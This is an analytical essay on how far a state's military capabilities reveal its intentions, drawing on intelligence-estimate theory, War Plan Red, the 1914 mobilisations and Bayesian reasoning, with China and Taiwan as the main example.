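# Does Military Capability Imply a Plan? How States Build Offensive Options and How Observers Infer Intent

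## What capability, plan and intention mean

A military capability is something a state is physically able to do, such as land an army on an island or destroy a city with a missile. An intention is what the state's leaders aim to do, either unconditionally or if certain conditions arise. Outsiders can often observe capabilities, because ships, silos and airfields are large and take years to build. Intentions are known only to a few people, who have reasons to hide them and may change their minds. Governments have therefore long had to judge how strongly a rival's buildup of forces suited to attack suggests that an attack is coming. Today this question comes up most often over China, which is enlarging both its nuclear arsenal and the forces it could land on Taiwan.

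In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, released its annual threat assessment. ODNI (2026) judged that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were continuing to develop "military plans and capabilities" for taking Taiwan by force if ordered to. It also judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute" an invasion in 2027. Both statements can be true because "plan" can mean either a document prepared by military staff or a leader's resolve to go to war.

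### Gross and net capability

In January 1956 the CIA's new in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, devoted an issue to clarifying the word "capabilities". Abbot Smith's lead article, *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, began with the American military dictionary's definition of enemy capabilities as courses of action that the enemy is physically capable of taking and that would affect one's own mission if the enemy took them. Because a government has no single mission, Smith replaced "mission" with the country's security interests.

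A capability under this definition is an action, so a count of tanks alone does not describe one. The analyst gathers data on equipment, supplies, terrain, morale and training, then works out what the enemy could do with them. Smith clearly distinguished this task, which an instructor can teach, from predicting what a state will do, which he said rests on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck".

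He then distinguished gross capability from net capability, a distinction that much public discussion of military build-ups still misses. Gross capability is what a state could do if nobody opposed it. Net capability is what it could achieve against the resistance it would probably meet. "The USSR has the capability to launch general war" is a statement of gross capability, and it would have been true even if launching that war were suicidal. An estimate that Communist China could take Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast, "if opposed by Chinese Nationalist forces only" is a statement of net capability. That estimate may change if the US Navy joins the defence, even if the Chinese forces stay the same.

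Each side's gross capability can also rise while its net capability stays the same, if both sides grow stronger in the same proportion. A headline that the PLA has doubled some class of landing ship therefore reports a rise in gross capability. The change in net capability depends on what Taiwan and the United States did in the same years.

Analysts had a practical reason to stop at the gross figure. Estimating how a Soviet attack on America would go requires knowing American war plans, which the intelligence agencies did not have. Two months after Smith's paper, they acknowledged this limit in the title of an estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956).

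In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, Kehm wanted to drop the distinction between gross and net capability. He argued that gross capability has no practical meaning, because without opposition the Soviet Union could do almost anything. In his view, every real capability is net and holds only for one stated set of circumstances, so there are as many net capabilities as there are situations. He is right about that last point, and it is a good reason to distrust any claim that China "can" or "cannot" take Taiwan if it doesn't specify the opponent, the year and the amount of warning. But he also conceded a category of "basic" capabilities, meaning what a state can produce and field without interference, which is close to what most people mean by "gross" capability and is roughly the part that satellites can count.

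### Which capabilities to take seriously

Any large state can harm others in so many ways that a full list would be useless. Smith let analysts leave a capability out of an estimate if it was trivial or if they judged that the state was unlikely to use it. Use might be unlikely, he said, because the action served none of the state's objectives, because political, moral or psychological constraints ruled it out, or because the consequences would be too bad to make it worthwhile.

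His example of the first was Britain and Iceland. Britain could certainly have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, and a conquest would have affected American security. No analyst worried about it, because it would have served no known British objective, "at least in time of peace". The qualification matters because British marines had landed in Reykjavik in May 1940, a month after Germany invaded Denmark, to make sure that the Germans did not get there first. Britain's reasons for taking Iceland had changed that spring, although its ability to do so had hardly changed.

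Smith was wary of his own grounds for leaving actions out of an estimate. Objectives change, sometimes without a change of government, and states often pursue several that conflict. Judgements about national character are even less reliable. Few people would have said beforehand that Tito, the Yugoslav communist leader, was psychologically capable of turning against Stalin, or that the United States was politically capable of abandoning isolationism. Smith advised analysts to treat everything physically possible as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible". The third ground, that an action would ruin the attacker, excluded very little, because such actions are mostly major military ones, which are too important to leave out however unlikely they are.

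An invasion of Taiwan stays on the list under the same tests. Unification is a declared Chinese objective, and no visible political or moral constraint forbids force. Only the third ground for removing it has any support, since ODNI reports that Chinese officials themselves see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging, with a substantial risk of failure. Under Smith's rule, that lowers the estimated probability of an invasion but doesn't remove the capability from the document.

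Analysts drop Iceland from the list and keep Taiwan on it entirely because of what they believe about British and Chinese aims. The "capabilities" approach therefore still requires them to judge intentions when deciding which capabilities deserve attention, although its admirers present it as the hard-headed alternative to guessing at intentions.

Accounts differ on how strictly the armed forces ever kept to estimating capabilities alone. Stech, in *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions*, a study for the US Navy's research office, wrote that military analysts were explicitly banned from estimating an adversary's intentions as recently as the 1950s. Kehm, writing in that decade and citing the army's field manual, described a looser rule. Intelligence officers were to say which capability the enemy would probably use whenever the evidence allowed it, and strategic estimates had covered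 intentions since at least the Second World War. Kehm's account is probably closer to the doctrine, but Stech's may better reflect officers' attitudes, since Kehm himself complained that they had come to equate analysing intentions with mind-reading or using a ouija board.

### From ability to order

There are several steps between owning a landing ship and sending it across a strait, but people don't clearly distinguish them in ordinary language. It helps to list them in order.

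| Rung | What is true at this rung | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The state has the ships, weapons and trained people that the action needs | Shipyards, silos, new units |
| Option | Commanders have organised and rehearsed those forces, so that leaders could choose the action at useful notice | Large joint exercises |
| Contingency plan | Staff officers have worked out how to fight a possible war, whether or not anyone intends to fight it | Leaked or captured documents |
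| Conditional intention | Leaders mean to act if some condition arises | Laws, speeches, private remarks |
| Decision | Leaders have committed themselves to a particular action, which they can still reverse | Intercepted conversations, well-placed agents |
| Order | Commanders have instructions to carry the action out | Forces readying and moving |

"They have a plan" can mean that staff officers have a contingency plan on file, that leaders would attack if some condition arose, or that they have already decided to attack. Arguments go wrong when the two sides use different meanings, as happened in one criticism of the 2026 assessment. James Fanell, a retired intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times (2026) that ODNI had falsely asserted that the Chinese Communist Party "does not have a plan to take Taiwan". ODNI had actually written that the PLA was developing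 plans, and had denied only a current decision to invade in 2027. Fanell's evidence was that two successive Chinese leaders had ordered the PLA to acquire the means to take the island, which bears on China's ability and options rather than on a decision to invade.

An order to get ready for an attack is easy to mistake for an intention to attack, because it is an order. American officials believe that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), analysts read that instruction as a target for readiness, and US officials now think an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, even though Xi has not withdrawn the instruction. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was refining options to take Taiwan by "brute force", as Army Times' *US assesses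 China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) recalled. That statement concerns a plan rather than an intention.

It is much easier to infer a plan from a decision than to infer either from a capability. An order to invade implies a decision, and a decision usually implies some plan, but a fleet implies neither. Evidence about capability is most powerful when a capability is missing. A state without the ships cannot make the crossing this year, whatever its leaders want, and as Smith noted, analysts can usually establish a physical incapacity fairly well. Once the ships exist, the observer still has to find out what the leaders intend. Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, described how people skip this step. They assume hostility without saying so, follow the maxim "when in doubt, assume the worst", and suppose that the other state means to build as much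 as it can. Their conclusion then seems to come from the evidence, when most of it came from these assumptions.

Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, raised a better objection to ODNI's judgement than Fanell's. He told The Washington Times that Xi could decide tomorrow that the United States was distracted and short of munitions, and go ahead. If the lower rungs of the ladder are all in place, a decision may take only an afternoon, and a finding of "no current plan" could soon be out of date. Kehm reports that an instructor at the US Army's staff college liked to make this point with a German general of the First World War who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because that general's army was already in the field, whereas an invasion fleet has to load and assemble first. Kehm also thought a government's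 intentions easier to estimate than a commander's, since observers can see the past conduct, domestic politics and economic circumstances that shape them. But nothing in the ladder refutes Schriver, so anyone who relies on the absence of a decision has to keep checking.

### Silence, denial and conditional threat

Commentators often say that a state has "no stated intent" to attack. They may mean that it has not said whether it will attack, has said it will not, or has said it will attack only in certain circumstances.

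Silence is the least informative evidence of intent. China has never publicly confirmed the 2027 readiness order, but observers learn very little from that, because governments rarely discuss such orders whether or not they mean to use force.

A denial is a state's statement that it will not take a particular action. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has publicly pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances, though the pledge leaves retaliation open. Denials can also be private and reported second-hand. In 2025, Donald Trump said Xi had assured him that China would not invade Taiwan while Trump was in office. Neither kind of denial proves intention, because a government preparing a surprise attack would have reason to say the same thing. But a public pledge that has stood for sixty years is stronger evidence than a reported remark, because China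 would lose some credibility on other matters by breaking it.

China's position on Taiwan is a conditional threat. When reporters asked about the ODNI assessment in March 2026, a spokeswoman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that China seeks peaceful unification but "will never promise to renounce the use of force", The Washington Times reported. Under China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, force would follow if Taiwan secedes, if some major event amounts to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. China has therefore stated an intention to use force under certain conditions, the third of which is so vague that Chinese leaders can decide for themselves when it holds. It is then useful for an observer to ask what would trigger the use of force. The officials in The Straits Times guess that it could be a fourth straight victory in Taiwan's 2028 election for the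 Democratic Progressive Party, which champions the island's separate identity.

### Planned use, deterrence and hedging

Force-building is the slow acquisition of ships, weapons, bases and trained units in peacetime. Any case of it has three competing explanations. The first is planned use, in which leaders have decided to attack, or firmly expect to, and are acquiring what they need for it.

The second is deterrence, which means discouraging an action by making its expected losses exceed its expected gain. Let *p* be the chance that an opponent's action succeeds, *G* the value of success and *L* the expected losses from trying. Deterrence works when the opponent believes that *L* is greater than *p* × *G*. A state can make success less likely or the attempt more painful, and forces that can attack are often good at the latter. This is Smith's third ground from the point of view of the deterring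 state, which is trying to make an action its opponent could take not worth taking.

The third explanation is hedging, which means acquiring an option against an uncertain future without deciding to use it. Hedging can make sense even when the option will probably never be needed. Suppose a landing fleet costs 10 units to build and keep, and would be worth 200 to the leaders if they needed it, after subtracting the costs of the war. The fleet is worth building if they put the chance of needing it above 10/200, or 5 per cent, so leaders who think it 90 per cent likely that they will never use the ships would still order them. Because such a fleet takes years to build, they have to order it before they know whether they will need it.

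One force can serve all three purposes. China's landing ships could carry out an invasion if Xi has privately decided on one. They also make the threat meant to keep Taiwan from declaring independence more credible, and they give his successors an option in the 2030s that they would otherwise lack. ODNI mentions two of these purposes together when it describes PLA capabilities for seizing Taiwan and for deterring American intervention. Nuclear missiles raise the same difficulty, since a warhead that can survive to retaliate can usually also be used to strike first.

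Officials in the same government may have different purposes for the same forces, and those purposes can change. An admiral may want ships for a war that the head of state considers a remote possibility. Leaders can also decide in a single meeting to use a fleet built as a hedge for a planned attack, and a satellite photograph taken the next morning would not reveal the change.

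## How armed forces come to build offensive options

Leaders who decide to attack must use forces their predecessors ordered, often ten or twenty years earlier. Those orders usually came from an administrative routine that armed forces repeat every few years, whether or not anyone has a particular war in mind.

### From political guidance to a plan on file

The usual process starts with political guidance, in which the government tells the armed forces what it wants them to be able to do. Xi's instruction to be ready by 2027 is one example, though most guidance is vaguer. Planners then imagine wars that would require those abilities and calculate how many ships, aircraft and soldiers each would need. Ministers decide how much of that they can afford, officials sign contracts, and units train with whatever arrives. Contingency plans come last because staff officers mostly write them for forces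 that already exist. A navy can therefore be planning for a possible war next year while it also plans its fleet for 2040.

NATO publishes an outline of its defence planning process, a four-year cycle of five steps. The members agree on political guidance, and the alliance then works out what forces it would need, divides these among the members as targets, helps them meet the targets and reviews the results. The cycle looks mainly at the next nineteen years. In *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, Lapsley and Vandier (2025) expected the targets then under discussion to shape national policies for two decades. NATO's current priorities include long-range weapons and large land formations. The alliance wants these to defend its members, but an army could also use either to attack Russia.

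The step from an imagined war to a list of forces explains how a defensive aim can produce offensive weapons. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, took the task of halting an army that invades a country such as Kuwait. Suppose the goal is to stop it within 100 kilometres of the border. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders must be ready almost from the first day. In one favourable case they succeed if all of the following hold:

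- The invaders average only 35 kilometres a day and stop after losing 1,000 armoured vehicles.
- The defenders suppress or evade the invaders' air defences within a day.
- They have the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters available at the outset, each destroying at least four vehicles a day.

Slowing the invaders that much might require bombing bridges and other choke points before the invasion begins. The government, which asked only for a way to protect an ally, then has a hundred strike aircraft within reach of the neighbour and a reason to attack first.

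Davis also insisted that "requirements" result from decisions and that nobody can simply deduce them from intelligence. When an outsider finds that a state wants forty landing ships, that number may be a compromise between an admiral who asked for sixty and a finance minister who offered thirty.

### Planning without a named enemy

For about four decades, American planners sized their forces against named enemies. From the 1960s they used the Soviet Union as a "bounding threat", reasoning that a force able to fight it could handle most other wars too. Davis calls this a trick that worked reasonably well because the Soviet threat was so large and varied. In the 1990s planners used Iraq and North Korea instead, and assumed larger threats from both than seemed likely to exist. So planners may name an enemy in a document partly to help them decide how large a force to keep.

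The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), which officials had largely completed before the attacks of 11 September, announced a move to capabilities-based planning. Planners would think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it might be or where. American forces should be able to defeat aggression in two overlapping conflicts and to win one of them decisively, "including the possibility of regime change or occupation", though the passage named no regime. The United States invaded Iraq eighteen months later, but an Iraqi official who read the report in October 2001 would have learned only that Washington wanted the means to occupy some country. Congress had already provided better evidence in 1998, when it declared that American policy should be to support Saddam Hussein's removal.

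Davis supported the new approach but thought people described it badly. He argued that nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against purely abstract threats. In his view, the real choice is between preparing for one or two detailed scenarios and preparing for a wide range of them. His illustrative list of fifteen scenarios included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. In six of them, the United States attacks targets ranging from rogue states to Latin American drug lords. Davis meant the list only to broaden planners' imaginations, but a foreign intelligence service could easily have mistaken it for a list of American ambitions.

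*Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) attacked capability-based planning, arguing that the 2001 review offered "a false clarity" and narrowed American strategy because it gave up the work of identifying adversaries in advance. If that is right, a government can own a very capable force without having thought hard about what it is for. The approach also deprives outside observers of a clue to the intended enemy, because a force designed against one enemy tends to fit that enemy's terrain, distance and defences.

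### Buying before deciding

Large forces take a long time to build. Australia chose an existing Spanish design for its two large landing ships in 2007 and commissioned them in 2014 and 2015. Its soldiers, sailors and aircrew then needed several more years to learn to operate from them together. A state that wants a whole landing fleet, including marines and helicopters, should expect to need a decade or more. Intentions can change much faster. In January 1950, the American secretary of state left South Korea outside the line the United States promised to defend in Asia. That June, President Truman ordered troops there within a week of the North Korean invasion.

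The original scenario for a force may matter little by the time the force is ready, as the American forces for the Persian Gulf show. In 1979 Davis was the lead author of a Pentagon study of possible wars in the region, which used a future Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as its example. The study led the Pentagon to buy ships that would wait at sea, loaded with equipment for three new Marine brigades. The designers said from the outset that the brigades could fight anywhere. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched the example to defending Iran, so a Soviet analyst who obtained the briefing papers in 1985 would have predicted a war there. Years later the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, turned the planners' attention back to Iraq. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, marines flew to Saudi Arabia and collected their equipment from those ships.

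How long a force takes to build also matters to the hedging calculation. Suppose a force costs 10 units, has a 10 per cent chance of being needed, and is worth 150 if needed, after subtracting the costs of the war. Buying it now has an expected value of 0.1 × 150 = 15, which is 5 more than its price.

The government could also wait and build the force only if the need arises. If it were sure of enough warning, waiting would be better, because it would pay the 10 units only in the one case in ten where it needs the force, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (150 − 10) = 14. If the need arises too suddenly to build in time, waiting gains nothing. Let *w* be the chance of enough warning. Waiting is then worth 14*w* and buying now is worth 5, so buying now is better when *w* is below about 36 per cent. Factories can make rifles in months, so *w* is high for them. It is probably quite low for a landing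 fleet, so states hedge by stockpiling ships that they would not stockpile if shipyards worked faster.

Real governments do not know any of these numbers. If the chance of need is 6 per cent instead of 10, the expected value falls to 9 and the purchase makes a loss. No intelligence agency can reliably tell 6 per cent from 10. Davis, who designed scorecards for choices like this, conceded that no rigorous method exists for trading one mission off against another. Without reliable numbers or a rigorous method, other motives can easily influence the decision.

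### Service interests, shipyards and disaster relief

Armed services have their own reasons to favour offensive forces. The political scientist Barry Posen described several in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. An attacker chooses the time and place, so officers can fight the battle they have rehearsed instead of the one the enemy prefers. Offensive operations also tend to require larger budgets and more freedom from civilian supervision. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) found similar pressures in France, Germany and Russia before 1914. French officers wanted to keep a long-serving professional army, while many politicians wanted to rely on reservists. Since the officers thought reservists were fit mainly for defence, a doctrine of all-out attack strengthened their case for a professional army.

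This theory explains some cases better than others. The French army of the 1930s, one of Posen's own cases, relied on fortifications, and he argued that civilians tend to overrule military preferences when they feel threatened. American planning for a Pacific war also fits only in part. In *Germany First*, a US Army history, Morton described a 1937 disagreement between the army and the navy over that planning. The navy's planners wanted an offensive to defeat Japan, while the army's planners, worried about Europe, wanted to hold a defensive line through Alaska, Hawaii and Panama. A general military preference for attack cannot explain that split. Service interest explains it somewhat better, because the navy would have led the offensive while the army had the difficult job of holding Manila Bay until the fleet arrived. Two senior officers eventually spent a month working out a compromise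 that kept the offensive.

States also buy military equipment to support industry and gain prestige. France ordered its third Mistral-class ship, which carries helicopters and landing craft, in 2009 as part of a stimulus package after the financial crisis. Thailand bought a small aircraft carrier in the 1990s, retired its jets within a decade and has since used the ship mostly for disaster relief. Observers could learn little about either country's war plans from these purchases.

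A state's intent is especially hard to infer from its amphibious ships because they have so many uses. A ship that can land a battalion without a port can also deliver water and doctors after an earthquake. Three states that own such ships have given quite different reasons for having them.

Japan built its amphibious force to defend its own territory. Its 2013 defence guidelines called for forces that could land on and recapture remote Japanese islands after an invasion, and in 2018 the army set up an amphibious brigade of about 2,100 people to do this. Retaking one's own island requires nearly the same skills as taking another country's, so the brigade's training is weak evidence of intent. The number of ships is better evidence, because Japan had only three large landing ships, far too few for a major invasion.

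Australia's early plans for its two large amphibious ships emphasised operations in neighbouring countries. A shortage of transport had embarrassed the government during its 1999 intervention in East Timor, and the 2013 defence white paper gave early priority to stabilisation and disaster relief in the region. One of the ships carried aid to Tonga after the volcanic eruption of January 2022. In 2023, with China in mind, a government review called for the army to reorganise for fighting along coasts and among islands, with long-range missiles. The purpose of the amphibious force had changed a good deal, although it still used the same two ships.

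Britain cited its duty to allies to justify its two assault ships, *Fearless* and *Intrepid*. By the late 1970s their main job was to carry marines to Norway if the Soviet Union attacked. A defence review in 1981 marked both for early disposal. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and seven weeks later both ships were landing British troops there, some 13,000 kilometres from home.

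All three governments were probably sincere about why they had bought or kept the ships, but those reasons do not bind a later government in a different crisis. A government with several true reasons also tends to publish the one that alarms its neighbours least, so a stated purpose of disaster relief is weak evidence that a government has no other use in mind.

### War Plan Red

A state can have a detailed plan for an invasion it does not intend to carry out, as the United States did for Canada between the world wars. Such a plan looks like much stronger evidence of intent than a ship does, because it names the enemy and the targets.

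The American army and navy gave each possible war a colour. Green was intervention in Mexico, Orange was war with Japan, and Red was war with the British Empire, in which Canada was Crimson. The historian John Major's *War Plan Red* traces the Red plan through the archives. In August 1920, less than two years after the United States and Britain had won the First World War as allies, Washington told its military attaché in London to find out whether Britain was planning a war with America. He replied that the British would try to "surround us with potential enemies". Serious work on the plan began only at the end of 1925.

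The American planners supposed that US exporters would push into British markets until Britain faced ruin and fought back. They expected Britain to assemble 14 battleships at Halifax, Nova Scotia, within forty days, and eventually to gather about 2.5 million men in Canada for an attack on the industrial north-east. They planned to respond by taking Canada. In the original plan, 25,000 men would seize Halifax by sea while a field army marched on Montreal and Quebec. Other forces would cross the border near Buffalo, Detroit and Sault Sainte Marie, and another would take Winnipeg to cut the railway across the country. The war aims included the "definite elimination of Red [Britain] as a strong competitor in foreign trade".

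In *U.S. and Canada Prepare for War Against … Each Other?*, an article for the US National Archives, Shockley (2019) noted that the US planners thought it "advantageous" if Canada did not stay neutral, because the United States could then use its superior manpower to overrun the country. The plan ran to 94 pages, according to TribLive's *U.S. planned Canada invasion* (2005). The secretaries of war and the navy approved it in 1930. Planners revised it slightly in 1935, and that winter the US First Army simulated the ground campaign against Halifax.

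A British agent who stole the American plan for war with Britain in 1936 would have been wrong to report that America meant to attack, even though the plan named an enemy, listed objectives, had two cabinet members' approval and had recently been rehearsed. In 1928 an army spokesman had called war with Britain "highly improbable in the near future". The planners studied such a war because only the Royal Navy could bring an attack to the American mainland, and because Canada lay next to America's factories. Morton found no sentiment for war on either side of the Atlantic. Neither the president nor Congress ever considered the plan.

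The United States also lacked much of the ability to carry out the plan. The regular army at home had 102,700 officers and men in 1930, or just under 400,000 with the National Guard and the organised reserve. The main fleet was on the Pacific coast to guard against Japan. The director of military intelligence advised against the Halifax landing because the Royal Navy would already be there, and the final plan kept the landing only for use if circumstances allowed. So a state can have a contingency plan without having the ability or the option to carry it out.

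Major describes Red as little more than a theoretical test of the General Mobilization Plan of 1928, which envisaged an army of 4.6 million. American officers had also long planned for war with Britain as a form of training. The U.S. Navy's *The United States Plans Invasion of Nova Scotia, Canada* traces this practice to a plan that the strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan drew up in 1890 and to Naval War College class exercises in 1894 and 1895. Major records that the chief of staff declared Red obsolete in October 1936, and a senior naval planner later dismissed it as "largely useless work".

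Morton judged a related study, Red-Orange, more favorably. It dealt with a joint attack by Britain and Japan, so American officers had to think about a war in two oceans. They recommended seeking a decisive result in the Atlantic first while standing on the defensive in the Pacific. The United States followed much the same strategy in the Second World War, with Britain as its ally.

CounterPunch (2018), a left-wing American newsletter, gives a less forgiving account, arguing that interest in invading Canada grew during the 1930s. As evidence, it says that as late as 1939 the army and naval war colleges gave priority to a project for capturing Halifax. They may well have, but the colleges set problems to teach officers how to move an army by sea, and Halifax was a familiar example. The general staff had already shelved the war plan by then.

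When the Pentagon released the file in the 1970s, the State Department protested that it was "very embarrassing", according to American Heritage's *War Never Was*. The magazine called the papers plans for "the American invasion of Britain", although Morton says that nobody planned a landing in the British homeland.

Canada drew up a similar plan in 1921. Defence Scheme No. 1, by Lieutenant Colonel James Sutherland Brown, its director of military operations, would have sent columns into American cities to buy time for British reinforcements to arrive. In a peace campaigner's newsletter, *If Trump invaded, would our military answer Carney's call?*, Staples (2026) recalled press reports that the Canadian armed forces had modelled an American invasion and that the prime minister, Mark Carney, had examined this "extreme tail risk". Trump had said in 2025 that he was very unlikely to use force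 against Canada and would rely on economic pressure, according to La Nación's *Por qué Canadá contempla una (improbable) invasión de EE. UU* (2026). Canada's modelling is a sensible response to a small chance of disaster and does not imply that Canada wants a war.

### When the option shapes the decision

Having a force can also change what leaders want to do with it. Once the government in the earlier example has spent its 10 units, it cannot recover them, so leaders in a crisis compare only the gains and losses of the war itself. Suppose using force in a quarrel would bring a net gain of 6. That would not justify building a 10-unit force, even if the government knew the quarrel was coming, but if the force already exists, fighting looks worthwhile. The chance that the force will be used is therefore higher than the 10 per cent that justified the purchase, because that figure counted only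 the emergencies the buyers had in mind.

Plans can have a similar effect, since leaders in a hurry have to choose among the operations their staffs have prepared. The usual example is Russia's mobilisation in July 1914. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Russia's foreign minister wanted to mobilise against Austria alone, to warn it without threatening Germany. The Russian generals had no workable plan for this and said that improvising one would wreck any later general mobilisation. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day.

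Germany's plan was more dangerous, because it required the army to defeat France before turning on Russia. The army had to advance through Belgium and seize the fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait. On 1 August 1914, a misleading report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible. In 1913 his staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment, and he said that an improvised one would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men.

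A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that no government wanted a general war in 1914, and that the railway schedules in their mobilisation plans dragged them all into one. Fritz Fischer had already argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly risked such a war in pursuit of dominance in Europe, which would mean the war plan served their aims. Marc Trachtenberg challenged the idea of lost control more directly in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that the statesmen fully understood that general mobilisation meant war when they ordered it. Historians also dispute how fixed the German plan was. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that the Schlieffen Plan, named after Moltke's predecessor, never existed as a real war plan, but several specialists have rejected his reading of the documents.

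Trachtenberg's view that leaders could still stop is more convincing than Taylor's view that they could not. The tsar cancelled his mobilization order once, and on 1 August the Kaiser held up the march into Luxembourg for several hours, until London made clear that it had not made the offer he thought it had. But Taylor was right that the plans restricted what leaders could choose. The Kaiser could have chosen peace that evening, or a war in both the west and the east, but Moltke refused him a war in the east alone. That refusal may have reflected Moltke's own preference as much as the limits of the railways, since Hermann von Staab, a German railway officer, published a book in the 1920s arguing that his colleagues could have redirected the army east. An eastern plan might not have kept the war smaller, because France was Russia's ally and might have attacked anyway.

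## How far a build-up should change an observer's estimate

A state that plans an attack usually has to build the forces for it, so a build-up is some evidence of a plan. That evidence is weaker because states also build such forces for many other reasons. Its strength depends on how likely the observer would be to see the build-up if leaders were planning an attack, and how likely if they weren't. Bayes' rule combines these two probabilities with what the observer believed beforehand.

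### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5 per cent chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form the rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds before the evidence are the observer's starting estimate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if leaders plan an attack, divided by its probability if they do not. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, however alarming the evidence looks.

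The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real state. An observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival plans to attack within the coming year, then learns that the rival has spent ten years enlarging its landing fleet. The probability of such a build-up is 0.95 for a state with such a plan and 0.5 for a state without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The odds that the rival plans to attack therefore rise from 1:19 to 1:10, a probability of about 9 per cent.

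People who say that a build-up is "exactly what you would do if you were planning an invasion" are usually right, but they have given only the probability of a build-up when a state is planning to invade (0.95). The probability of a build-up when it is not (0.5) matters just as much, and estimating it requires considering the states that built up similar forces and did not invade.

Now suppose the rival mobilises, meaning that it rapidly readies, supplies and moves forward the forces it already has. If the probability of this is 0.9 when leaders plan an attack and 0.05 when they do not, the ratio is 18. That raises the odds of a plan from 1:10 to 1.8:1, a probability of about 64 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the 0.05. If states without a plan mobilised 15 per cent of the time, because they hold large exercises or like to make threats, the estimate would rise only to about 38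 per cent. If they did so 2 per cent of the time, it would reach about 82 per cent.

The 64 per cent estimate also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among states with a plan, and among states without one, a build-up does not change the chance of mobilisation. That assumption is false here because a state cannot load a landing fleet it does not have. In the extreme case where only states with a build-up ever mobilise, the chance of seeing both in a state without a plan is just the chance of seeing mobilisation, 0.05, whereas multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In a state with a plan, the chance of seeing both is 0.9. The build-up then adds no evidence once the observer has seen mobilisation, so the combined ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18 instead of 34, and the estimate rises from 5 per cent to 49 instead of 64.

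Counting one build-up many times causes worse errors. Suppose an analyst receives a report of new landing ships every year for ten years and treats each as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The ten reports together multiply the odds of a planned attack by about 613, raising its estimated probability from 5 to 97 per cent. But the ships probably all come from a single approved programme, so after the first few reports, the rest were to be expected whether or not anyone planned an attack.

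### Having a capability and lacking one

Finding no fleet should change the observer's estimate more than finding one. A state that planned to attack within the year would lack the fleet with probability 0.05, and a state with no such plan would lack it with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.1, so the odds that the state plans to attack within the year fall tenfold, while finding the fleet nearly doubled them.

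This asymmetry is hard to see when the observer starts at 5 per cent, because finding no fleet lowers the estimate to about 0.5 per cent and finding one raises it to 9, a change of four or five points either way. It is much clearer when the observer starts at 50 per cent. Finding the fleet then raises the estimate to 66 per cent, and finding no fleet cuts it to 9.

Even if every state planning an attack has a fleet, the likelihood ratio for having one is only 1 divided by the probability that a state without a plan has one. If half of the states without a plan have fleets, the ratio is at most 2. To move from 5 per cent to even odds, an observer needs a ratio of 19, which requires a force that no more than about one in nineteen states without a plan would have built in the same position. Few ordinary weapons are that rare. The absence of something indispensable can lower the estimate without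 any such limit, because the ratio can fall to zero.

Some forecasting methods start from this asymmetry. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, an article for intelligence analysts, proposes that forecasters set out the pathway of steps and conditions that must come before an event, such as a Russian invasion of Ukraine. If a required step has not happened, the event is not about to happen. If the step has happened, the forecaster has learned less, because many pathways begin with the same steps and most of them do not end in war.

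A missing capability is strong evidence against a planned attack only if the attacker needs it, and observers have misjudged what an attacker needs. In February 1941 the US Navy Department told its fleet commander at Pearl Harbor that aircraft needed about 23 metres of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and the harbour was about 12 metres deep. The department partly withdrew that advice in June, but the battleships still had no torpedo nets in December, when Japanese aircraft attacked them with torpedoes that had wooden fins for shallow water. A missing capability is also evidence only about a particular action and period. A state without landing ships could still blockade an island, and it may have ordered a fleet of them for 2040.

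### Why hedging looks like planning

The 0.5 in the example is an average over very different states. Suppose that half the states without a plan want the option of attacking, as a hedge or a deterrent, and build up with probability 0.9. The other half do not want that option and build up with probability 0.1, perhaps for disaster relief. The average is still 0.5, but the observer now has three explanations to compare.

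| Explanation | Estimate before | Probability of the build-up | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders plan to attack | 5% | 0.95 | 9% |
| Leaders want the option, as a hedge or deterrent | 47.5% | 0.9 | 82% |
| Leaders have no interest in the option | 47.5% | 0.1 | 9% |

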